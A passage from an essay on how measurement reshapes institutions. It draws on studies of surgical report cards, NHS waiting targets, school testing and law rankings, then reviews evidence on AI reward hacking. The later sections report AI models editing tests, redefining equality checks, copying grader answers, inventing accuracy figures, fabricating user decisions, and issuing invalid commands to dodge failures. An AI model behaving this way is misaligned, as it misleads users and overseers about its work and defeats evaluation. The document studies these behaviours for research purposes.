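An AI's reading can also introduce categories that nobody notices. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* acknowledges the risk that people could claim AI frees institutions from standardisation when it only makes the standardisation harder to see. A form with four boxes obviously leaves things out, but a fluent summary looks complete even if the model has described every family's troubles in terms that suit one culture. The paper also discusses the philosopher Karen Barad's argument that making something readable changes it. For instance, a recommender that sorts people by musical taste may make some tastes easier to have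 and others harder to express.

### Reading everything means watching everyone

An AI model needs a tenant's letters to understand her situation, and it would understand more with her medical notes and messages. An office that held all this could help her better, or could use it to find a reason to evict her. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* draws a comparison with George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state needs legions of spies and informants to police people's thoughts. An AI model could do much of that work from data that people have already put online. Old registers recorded only a few facts about each person, but in occupied Amsterdam those were enough for the Nazis to identify Jewish residents for deportation.

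People who know a machine is reading may also write differently. A patient might leave out a relapse, and a caseworker might add phrases that help secure funding. The notes would then become less informative just as the office came to rely on them.

*Seeing Like a Data Structure* describes this as part of a larger pattern, arguing that software repeats the simplifications Scott described, but faster and almost everywhere. For example, some restaurants have named themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to suit the search function in map apps. On this view, better algorithms won't help, because the mistake is forcing a messy world into rigid categories.

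Its examples don't quite prove that. Restaurants choose such names because map searches match words, and the trick might not work on a model that understood what diners wanted. Supporters of thick description could therefore blame the names on search systems that read poorly. But the model Mahmoud and colleagues trained found a way to please graders that read very well, so better reading may just lead to more sophisticated tricks.

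The essay's more serious point is that when AI tools read the raw data and other tools act on the result, the world may become legible to something, "but not to the person who actually is in charge". This is close to Critch's fear. Even with excellent AI readers, a complicated society would still be unreadable to the people responsible for it unless they could check the readers' output.

Staff could check a sample, as *Meaning Is Not A Metric* suggests. Suppose an AI model summarises 100,000 complaints and staff reread 500 of them at random. If the model misreads one complaint in fifty, they should find about ten mistakes and realise something is wrong. But if it misreads every complaint from a group of 200 people who describe their problems in an unusual way, the sample will contain only one of these on average, and more than a third of the time it will contain none. Staff could choose to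 reread more of the unusual complaints, but they would probably have to rely on the model to find them.

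## Evidence from measured hospitals, schools and universities

Hospitals, schools and universities have worked under published scores for decades, and researchers have studied the effects, in some cases using records on more than a million people. These studies are the best available evidence on how organisations respond to being judged by numbers, and they show that many improve and change what gets counted at the same time.

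### Heart surgeons who chose healthier patients

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing how many patients died after coronary bypass surgery at each hospital. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania started publishing both later that year. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took hard cases wouldn't automatically look worse. But a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that aren't in the states' data. Each surgeon also does few enough operations that bad luck can change the death rate a lot. If a surgeon does 100 bypasses a year and two of the patients usually die, one more death raises the published rate by half.

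Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?*, using records from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with the other states between 1987 and 1994. Most bypasses are planned, so surgeons can usually decide who gets one, but hospitals have far less say over who arrives with a heart attack. The researchers therefore followed 1.77 million heart attack patients as well as the 970,000 people who had a bypass.

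Once the figures came out, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier people. Bypass patients' hospital costs in the year before surgery, a rough measure of how ill they were, fell by about 4 to 5% relative to other states, while heart attack patients' earlier costs didn't fall. Surgeons also did more bypasses on heart attack patients, but only on the healthier ones. Sicker patients got fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way of opening a blocked artery, even though these report cards covered only bypasses. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 9.4%, and more of them had another heart attack. The evidence on whether more of them died is less clear, because the result depends on when the report cards are assumed to have taken effect in New York.

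When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had a bypass, they found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Taken alone, that result would have looked like a success, and earlier studies that found similar falls had credited better care. Like the invented help desk's score, the published death rates could be perfectly accurate and still mislead, because some of the hard cases never had surgery and so weren't counted.

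The report cards did some good, since more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. The study covers at most four years of published report cards, and hospitals may have improved later. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke as finding both patient selection and better quality when report cards are public. Still, a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite supports the main finding, with 63% of cardiac surgeons saying the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

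### Waiting times in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) is the best counterexample, though it also has some of the most inventive cheating. From 2001, the government rated each NHS trust (an organisation that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances) from zero to three stars. The rating drew on about 50 kinds of target but stressed a few key ones, including waiting times. Managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet production targets.

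The reported results were impressive. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost no patients on waiting lists in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Bevan and Hood collected evidence that some of this was false reporting. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. In some trusts' records, a suspicious number of ambulances arrived just inside eight minutes and very few arrived just after. Auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four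 hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey remembered it taking four hours or less. Patients can misjudge time, so cheating may not explain the whole gap.

Other tactics left the records true but changed what happened to patients. Some hospitals kept people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. In many areas, patients couldn't book an appointment with a family doctor more than two days ahead, because the target was to see people within 48 hours. These are simplifications in the sense used here, because they changed how patients waited and booked in order to make the targets easier to meet.

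The worst harm came from neglecting follow-up appointments, which no target covered. One large hospital cancelled and delayed them to meet its target for new eye patients. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

Nobody systematically checked how common gaming was, partly because ministers had little reason to look for flaws in their own success. The inquiries that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in 7 to 33% of organisations. The lowest figure comes from spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, which found reporting errors at 19 trusts but deliberate misreporting at only three. Bevan and Hood concluded that reported performance had improved dramatically, but that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real.

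### Looking for the predicted harm

Scotland shared England's health policy until 1999 and then chose not to adopt the new regime, so researchers could use it as a comparison. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared hospital records from the two countries for 1997 to 2004, leaving out the year of transition. England was due to cut its maximum wait for planned treatment in steps from 18 months to six.

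Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded fell by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11%, so English hospitals didn't shorten waits by treating fewer people. The researchers found no drop in emergency admissions and no sign that patients went home sooner. Deaths within 30 days of admission, including those from heart attacks, fell faster in England.

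That last result calls for some caution, because a target for planned surgery is unlikely to reduce heart attack deaths. Something else was probably also improving in England, and it could have masked some harm from the targets. Propper and colleagues partly address this by comparing English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting list that would breach the target unless treated within three months. Hospitals under more pressure did not have higher death rates.

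Much of the hospitals' response was real work, but they also fiddled with their waiting lists. For each extra percentage point of pressure, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, removed 14 more from the list and suspended eight more, which stopped the clock on their waits. Propper and colleagues think the removals were probably harmless tidying or too few to affect overall results. But they acknowledge that their quality measures cover only people whom hospitals treated, and that some of the people removed may never have been treated.

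Later work mostly confirms that waits fell, but raises concerns about how some hospitals shortened them. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, where hospitals had similar policies and resources but faced different consequences for missing a target. Propper and colleagues report that this comparison also showed shorter waits in England. *The Asymmetric Effects of Waiting Time Targets in Health Care* (Dimakou, Dimakou and Basso, 2015) found that some hospitals treated everyone faster, while others shortened long waits by lengthening short ones.

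The four-hour emergency target produced a similar dispute. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. They found that waits became much shorter. They also looked for the harms that critics had predicted, neglect of unmeasured work and faked improvement, and found no evidence of either.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found distortion in records of individual visits from 2011 to 2013, with departures from emergency departments piling up just before the four-hour deadline. By then, a hospital that missed its weekly target paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, around twice what it earned from an average patient. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cites figures showing that 66% of emergency patients admitted to a ward moved there in the last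 ten minutes before the deadline.

Gruber and colleagues estimated what the pattern of waits would have looked like without the target. For the patients it affected, they found that the target:

- cut waits by 19 minutes, or 8%
- led doctors to order more tests and admit more people
- reduced deaths within 30 days by 14%, although the reduction shrank to 3% after a year

The additional patients on the wards used so few resources that the researchers think many of the admissions were placeholders to stop the clock. A placeholder admission is a simplification, because the patient really leaves the emergency department. The government's payments for ward care also rose by about 5%.

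Shorter waits, rather than the placeholder admissions, probably saved the lives. Deaths fell more at the levels of illness where the target saved more time. The fall didn't vary with how crowded the wards were, even though crowding strongly affected how many extra people doctors admitted. The study has no records from before the target, so the estimate assumes that patients whom staff hurried through before four hours resembled the others. The researchers compared the two groups on several characteristics and found no difference.

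In this case, a crude target led to obvious gaming but still seems to have done a lot of good, so gaming alone doesn't show that a target has failed.

### Test scores in American schools

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every US state to test its pupils each year and hold schools accountable for the results. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) compared states that already had such a system with states that had to introduce one. It measured achievement with the National Assessment of Educational Progress rather than the tests that schools were judged on. The National Assessment had no consequences for schools, so teachers had little reason to drill for it.

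By 2007, fourth-grade maths scores had risen by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Eighth-grade maths also improved, mainly among low achievers. There was no evidence of a gain in reading. The maths gain probably reflects real learning. Dee and Jacob's follow-up, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), found that younger pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds gained the most.

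*Left Behind by Design* (2010), by Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach, studied Chicago schools that earned credit for each pupil who passed but none for a weak pupil who improved and still failed. It compared pupils' scores with what their earlier results predicted. Pupils in the middle of the range gained noticeably in reading and maths, but the weakest pupils didn't. Counting passes is a simple way to summarise a school, but it gives teachers little reason to spend time on pupils far below the passing mark.

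The Chicago result seems to conflict with Dee and Jacob's finding that low-scoring fourth-graders across the country gained in maths. Both studies could be right, because Chicago is one city and its weakest pupils may have been much further from the pass mark than low scorers elsewhere.

Schools could also change who took the test. Brian Jacob studied Chicago's school accountability policy in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005). Scores rose sharply on the test that counted, but younger pupils did no better on a lower-stakes state test. Teachers placed more pupils in special education, held more back a year, and spent less effort on science and social studies. David Figlio found in *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006) that Florida schools gave low-scoring pupils longer suspensions than high-scoring pupils for similar misbehaviour. The gap widened around test time, but only in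 the grades whose scores counted.

Suspending a weak pupil keeps them out of the exam, much as the help desk's form keeps out hard queries. This example is particularly unpleasant because the child also misses lessons.

### Law schools and their rankings

Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's work on law schools, which Nguyen uses to illustrate value capture, also explains how rankings change the schools. Their *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) uses interviews with law school staff to identify two main mechanisms.

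A ranking can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Two schools may differ by so little that chance decides which ranks higher. But applicants with good grades choose the higher one, and lawyers who fill in the magazine's reputation survey remember where each school stood last time. The higher school then gets stronger students and a better reputation, so next year's ranking will accurately record a difference that the earlier ranking helped create.

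The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. A school that trains lawyers for poor neighbourhoods isn't obviously better or worse than one that trains legal scholars. But once both have a rank, even people who know nothing else about them can see which is "ahead".

Law schools responded to the magazine's ranking by moving scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some put students with weaker scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking left out at the time, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, because the ranking counted graduates in work. All of these tactics produced true figures. Interviews can show how schools reacted, but not whether the country ended up with worse lawyers, which nobody has a good way to measure.

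### What separates the good targets from the bad

The cases differ in three ways that seem to matter.

| | Could organisations choose their cases? | Was the measure close to the goal? | Was there an outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass death rates | Yes | No, it left out people who never had surgery | Not on people turned away |
| Waits for planned treatment | Partly, by suspending or removing patients | Yes | Occasional spot checks |
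| Four-hour emergency target | Hardly, but they could hold patients outside or admit them early | Yes for waiting, no for quality of care | Patient surveys |
| School tests | Partly, through special education and suspensions | Partly | Yes, a national test without consequences |
| Law school rankings | Yes | No | Little |

Control over cases probably matters most for simplification. Dranove and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they also looked at California and Wisconsin. Those states published death rates for everyone with a given illness, whether or not they had surgery, so a surgeon couldn't improve the figure by refusing to operate. They found no robust sign that doctors there avoided sicker patients, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell slightly. But California's report cards took effect only in the last year of the data, and both states used less detailed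 records that doctors may have ignored.

The second column can be deceptive. Patients do care about deaths after surgery, but that measure covers only people who had an operation, and the goal is fewer deaths among everyone who needs treatment. A short wait, by contrast, is good in itself and turned out to save lives. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives a contrasting example. A teacher who gives marks for asking questions, because students who ask them learn more, will probably get a lot of pointless questions.

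Outside checks are good at exposing false reports and higher scores that don't reflect real improvement. Chicago's second test showed that younger pupils hadn't learned as much as the first suggested, and patient surveys cast doubt on the times hospitals recorded. Outside checks are much less useful against simplification unless they include the people the score no longer counts. Dranove and colleagues could see what surgeons were doing only because Medicare also kept records of patients who never had a bypass.

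Money may have mattered as well, because a hospital that can't afford to improve can meet a target only by gaming it. England's targets came with a large increase in health spending, so hospitals could pay for more operations. Propper and colleagues found that the extra resources didn't explain the result statistically, but think they probably made it easier to reorganise services. They also suggest that staff worked harder because nearly everyone agreed long waits were a scandal, and that hospitals could plan ahead because the government had announced the later targets in advance. The Health Foundation's *On targets* advises policymakers to rely less on penalties and more on helping local services build the capacity to improve.

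The five cases fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that strong incentives are most dangerous where important work goes unmeasured, but they differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributes.

### How far this carries over to AI

Doctors and teachers care about more than their scores, which limits how far they will go to raise them. Bevan and Hood describe "saints" who report their own failures even when nobody has asked. St George's, a London trust, suspended heart and lung transplants after runs of bad results, before the government had withdrawn its status as a transplant centre. In a King's Fund survey, a significant minority of consultants felt that waiting targets could clash with their clinical judgement, but the researchers found no evidence that less serious cases had displaced more serious ones. Some of England's success may be due to doctors who refused to put targets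 ahead of clinical need.

An AI system that schedules operations has no professional pride. It may have learned something similar from its training, but if its developers reward it only for short waits, that reward will not make it hesitate before removing a frail patient from the list. Bevan and Hood also worry that honest organisations learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming too. That took years in the NHS, but training could do the same to an AI system much faster, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

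However, managers cheated partly because they feared being sacked, and they could hide what they did among thousands of ordinary decisions. Developers can examine an AI system far more closely. Dranove and colleagues needed eight years of national records to show that surgeons were avoiding sick patients. A developer could run a test that is impossible with a surgeon: give a scheduling system the same 10,000 patient files twice, once with instructions to keep death rates low and once without, and see within hours which patients it turned away.

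This kind of test would catch a system that selects patients directly, but not one that makes booking so tedious that frail people stop trying, because the test uses patient files rather than people who are trying to book.

Checking also works less well if the system can tell when it is happening. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him by 1988. But they think that if Shipman had known about the method and its threshold while practising, he would probably have kept his death count just below the threshold.

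## Whether AI systems cheat the score or change the world

New York's surgeons changed who got an operation, and English hospitals both changed how patients waited and falsified some waiting times. In the main recent studies, AI systems also got scores they hadn't earned, by copying known answers, rigging tests, making false reports or neglecting whatever the tests didn't cover. Only three cases count as simplification, and all three involve AI systems that write software.

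This kind of cheating is older than language models. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a game-playing program that drove its boat in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race, and a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball so that it seemed to have grabbed the ball.

### Tests designed to catch cheating

Most of the evidence comes from coding, because programmers already check code with automatic tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered such tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. They told the AI models to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty test. Code that followed the instructions would fail the altered tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

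GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 76% of one set of realistic repair tasks and 54% of another, but on only 2.9% of a set of short problems. Some models edited the tests. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true, counted how often the test had called their code and changed the answer to match, or wrote special answers for the test's exact inputs.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the harder repair tasks, letting it stop and ask for a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. But instructions don't always help this much. Rogero cites a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts, and in 70% when told not to reward hack. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts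 in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

No model can pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench* honestly, which may make cheating look more common than it is in normal work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly. One task was to find certain records in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 came across a file meant for the grader and finished in two steps by copying the answers from it. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and test a prediction program. It read the checking script, saw that the script never opened the program, and handed in an empty program file and invented accuracy figures.

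The models cheated in between 0% and 13.9% of runs. Simple precautions, such as removing the grader's files from the agent's reach, cut the rate by 88% without reducing the models' success at the tasks. Thaman ran only 40 separate tasks per model, so small differences between models mean little.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents write more code than anyone can read. Its 30 tasks range from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points on programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs of over 25,000 lines. A 100-point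 gap means the code passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests as its compiler.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent that tried its best and connected the features badly would produce the same gap. Some of the gap probably comes from agents neglecting whatever the visible tests left out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts.

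### Audits of ordinary runs

Researchers can also look for cheating in tests that weren't designed to elicit it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had found the published fix rather than working one out. When Cursor blocked web access and removed the projects' history, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

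From these figures, the model seems to have looked up about 55% of all the answers. The success rate fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those problems without looking.

A programmer who found a published fix at work would be right to use it. The US standards agency NIST therefore judges cheating on an evaluation by whether the solution defeats the evaluator's purpose, not by whether the model broke a rule. On that view, Cursor's audit shows that the benchmark measured skill poorly, but not that the model would serve a customer badly.

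The research organisation Transluce provides better evidence about customers. Its August 2026 paper, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from Transluce's own work. It looked for "overselling", or telling users that work is more complete or better checked than the record supports. An AI judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by asking another AI model to argue against any case the judge called severe.

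In one session, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up answers, recorded them as the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user later asked where the answers had come from.

The rate is much lower than in most of the benchmarks, partly because it counts only severe cases and partly because ordinary work contains fewer traps. It may be higher on work that is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that such work makes problems like overselling more common, though this is the impression of one researcher who often uses AI for it.

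### Sorting the cheats

| Way of raising the score | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|
| False report | Invented accuracy figures for an empty file; recorded decisions that the user never made |
| Tampering | Edited the tests; redefined "equals"; wrote code that recognises the test's inputs |
| None of the three | Copied a known answer; built features that work separately but not together |
| Simplification | No cases in these benchmarks and audits |

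Code that recognises the test's inputs counts as tampering because, like Volkswagen's emissions software, it behaves well only during the test.

The last row is weak evidence that AI systems don't simplify. A benchmark gives a model a fixed list of tasks and scores every one, so the model can't turn away the hard ones or change who sends them. To find simplification, researchers have to study systems that can affect which tasks they receive.

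### Do stronger models cheat more?

The studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when Cursor blocked access to the answers, while the newer Opus 4.8 lost 14. Jain found no similar rise among GPT models. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models.

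Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. In *ImpossibleBench*, a weak model that tries to rig a test and fails looks honest, so the measured cheating rate rises with skill. The rate falls with skill in *SpecBench* because poor work looks like cheating. Task difficulty may also explain some of the disagreement. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A stronger model may therefore cheat less on any given task, because it can do the work, but still cheat when people give it something harder.

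### What training teaches

Developers sometimes discover a cheat because a score rises too fast. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model at the AI company Poolside whose score on a coding benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That score would have put the model above much larger ones. The task files still contained the projects' history, and the model had learned to exploit it.

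Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share a design and early training. DeepSeek-V3, which learned its later skills mostly from worked examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned them by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. The rest of their later training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

A model that cheats may have learned a single trick, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call the second, more general habit reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model whose goal is to help will behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness.

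In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pursue what their grader rewards or what their developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. To change what the models believed, they trained one copy on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

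| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers saw a similar trend, averaged over 14 coding tests, with harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and left out the grader, training changed the results much less, so the later models hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

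None of these versions had gone through safety training, and the tests covered only coding. The result may also not generalize. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to produce reward-seeking automatically.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a theory of when training makes AI systems seek reward. They measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Their framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings. Working out what the grader wants is one such strategy, because it can raise the score on every test, while a trick specific to one test doesn't help on the next. *Physics of RL* reaches the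 same conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start.

This matters because developers usually add variety to make models more broadly useful. A reward-seeking model would presumably simplify its surroundings wherever that scored better than honest work, even if it had never seen that opportunity before.

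But training can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a method from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread, based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in reward matched the actual gains fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79. If simplification follows the same rule, a model that almost never tries it will be slow to learn it, even if it earns a high reward.

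### When one agent copies another

Agents increasingly work in teams, where each agent's work becomes part of the others' surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and instructions not to cheat to pass it. In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

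Agents working in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw these cheats still cheated. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this.

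Vaid thinks agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission and also learn how to cheat from the record. Both explanations fit the results. Agents copied accepted cheats most often, but many copied rejected ones too, and no honest solution could pass the faulty test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. With one planted cheater and no labels showing what the system had accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three more rounds, 12% of agents were cheating, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

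When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

All these cheats were ways to beat a test, but a simplification could spread the same way, as hasty resettlement did among Tanzania's regions. If an agent reads in a shared record that another agent met its target by closing difficult cases, it might start closing its own difficult cases.

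### Dropping features and avoiding hard tasks

GSO is a benchmark that tests how well AI models can speed up existing code. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that some models got faster times by removing features. The measured speedups were real, but the programs were worse. This first of the three cases of simplification resembles the German foresters' decision to clear out everything except the timber, though a programmer could restore the missing features in minutes.

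The other two cases come from a product that people were using. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. The company turns these reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours.

Composer often has to issue commands, such as opening a file. Cursor at first left any session with an invalid command out of the training data. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. This is steering, because it changed which cases entered the score, much as the long form did at the invented help desk. The user with the hard task still didn't get help. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

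The third case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose an edit scores 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 point if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. On a task with a 40% chance of success, an edit loses 0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores better. Many users would prefer the attempt. Questions are often useful, but Cursor's reward did not discourage asking too many. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until the company noticed and changed the reward.

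Cursor's researchers also mention models that split code into needlessly small functions to improve a measure of complexity. This would closely match the French houses with few windows, since the code really is in smaller pieces and the measure is accurate. It isn't one of the three because the researchers mention it only in passing.

They argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who need working code will complain, and each complaint helps fix the reward. This is reasonable when the users are programmers who can see that something is wrong. In one trial of the new training, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The product probably improved, but the number would also have fallen if unhappy users had left.

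### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

Composer changed which tasks it attempted without changing what its users wanted. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms designed to get clicks have learned to change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. If he is right, simplification has already affected billions of people. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithms may push users towards extremes.

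In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) agree that recommenders could have this incentive. It exists when a system's choices can change a user and that change affects the system's later rewards. But a system may never act on an incentive, perhaps because it has too little data or because it learned a simpler strategy in training.

Whether an AI system changes the world depends largely on how long a period its reward covers. A recommender rewarded only for the next click gains little by changing people slowly, because one video can't make anybody addicted, but it has more to gain if it is rewarded for months of viewing. Krueger and colleagues' toy recommender narrowed its users' interests, but the researchers had designed those simulated users so that it could change their interests.

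Evidence from real platforms is hard to get. Carroll and colleagues point out that outside researchers need the company's permission to study a recommender in use, and that companies rarely agree to research that could embarrass them. People's tastes also change on their own, so researchers have to estimate how users would have changed without the algorithm. Better predictions alone don't prove Russell's point, because a system also predicts people better as it learns more about them.

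A platform could test the claim by giving randomly chosen users recommendations trained only on the next click, and other users recommendations trained on months of viewing. If the second group became easier for one outside program to predict, that would support Russell. For now, he has a good argument about why changing people would improve a recommender's results, but the claim that recommenders have made people more predictable is much harder to establish. Cursor's two cases are smaller but better supported, because the company could see what its model was doing and why that behavior was rewarded.

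### Do the four conditions hold today?

Many AI agents can now change the thing their score measures, which is the first of the four conditions for harmful simplification. A coding agent can remove a feature, and an assistant can influence which jobs its users give it.

Whether training rewards them for doing so depends on the method. Training on live users can reward a system for avoiding hard tasks, as it did with Composer's broken commands. Keeping whichever version performs best with customers can do the same.

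Simplifying is easier than improving on some tasks but not on others. o3 needed two steps instead of eight when it copied the grader's answers, and models that rarely cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder ones. As models improve, honest work will become easier than cheating for many of today's tasks, but people will give the models harder ones.

Even in coding, overseers miss wrong answers more often than developers might hope. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from a widely used benchmark and found that the tests for more than a quarter of them accepted a wrong solution. Across 134 sets of results from leading models, success rates were about 14 percentage points higher on tasks with weak tests than on equally difficult tasks with sound ones. Some of the successes on the weakly tested tasks were probably wrong answers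 that nobody noticed.

All four conditions held at Cursor until the company saw from its edit counts that Composer was making fewer edits. A benefits office whose AI system discouraged people from applying would have no comparable number to watch unless it knew how many people needed help.

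## How people and institutions adapt to what AI can be scored on

Cursor's model learned to avoid the cases that lowered its score. Elsewhere, people often make the changes themselves before any AI system does, by choosing tasks that a computer can check or by changing how they work and describe themselves so that a machine can process the information.

### Building the world around the machine

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls one version of this "enveloping". In industrial robotics, a robot's envelope is the space it can reach, and engineers lay out the factory so that everything the robot needs is inside it. Floridi's household example, in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which a very simple machine could wash plates, rather than a robot that washes them at the sink as a person does. People then learned to load the box.

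People redesigned kitchens around dishwashers for convenience, not to monitor the machines. The change was mostly useful, and people who own hand-painted plates can still wash them in the sink.

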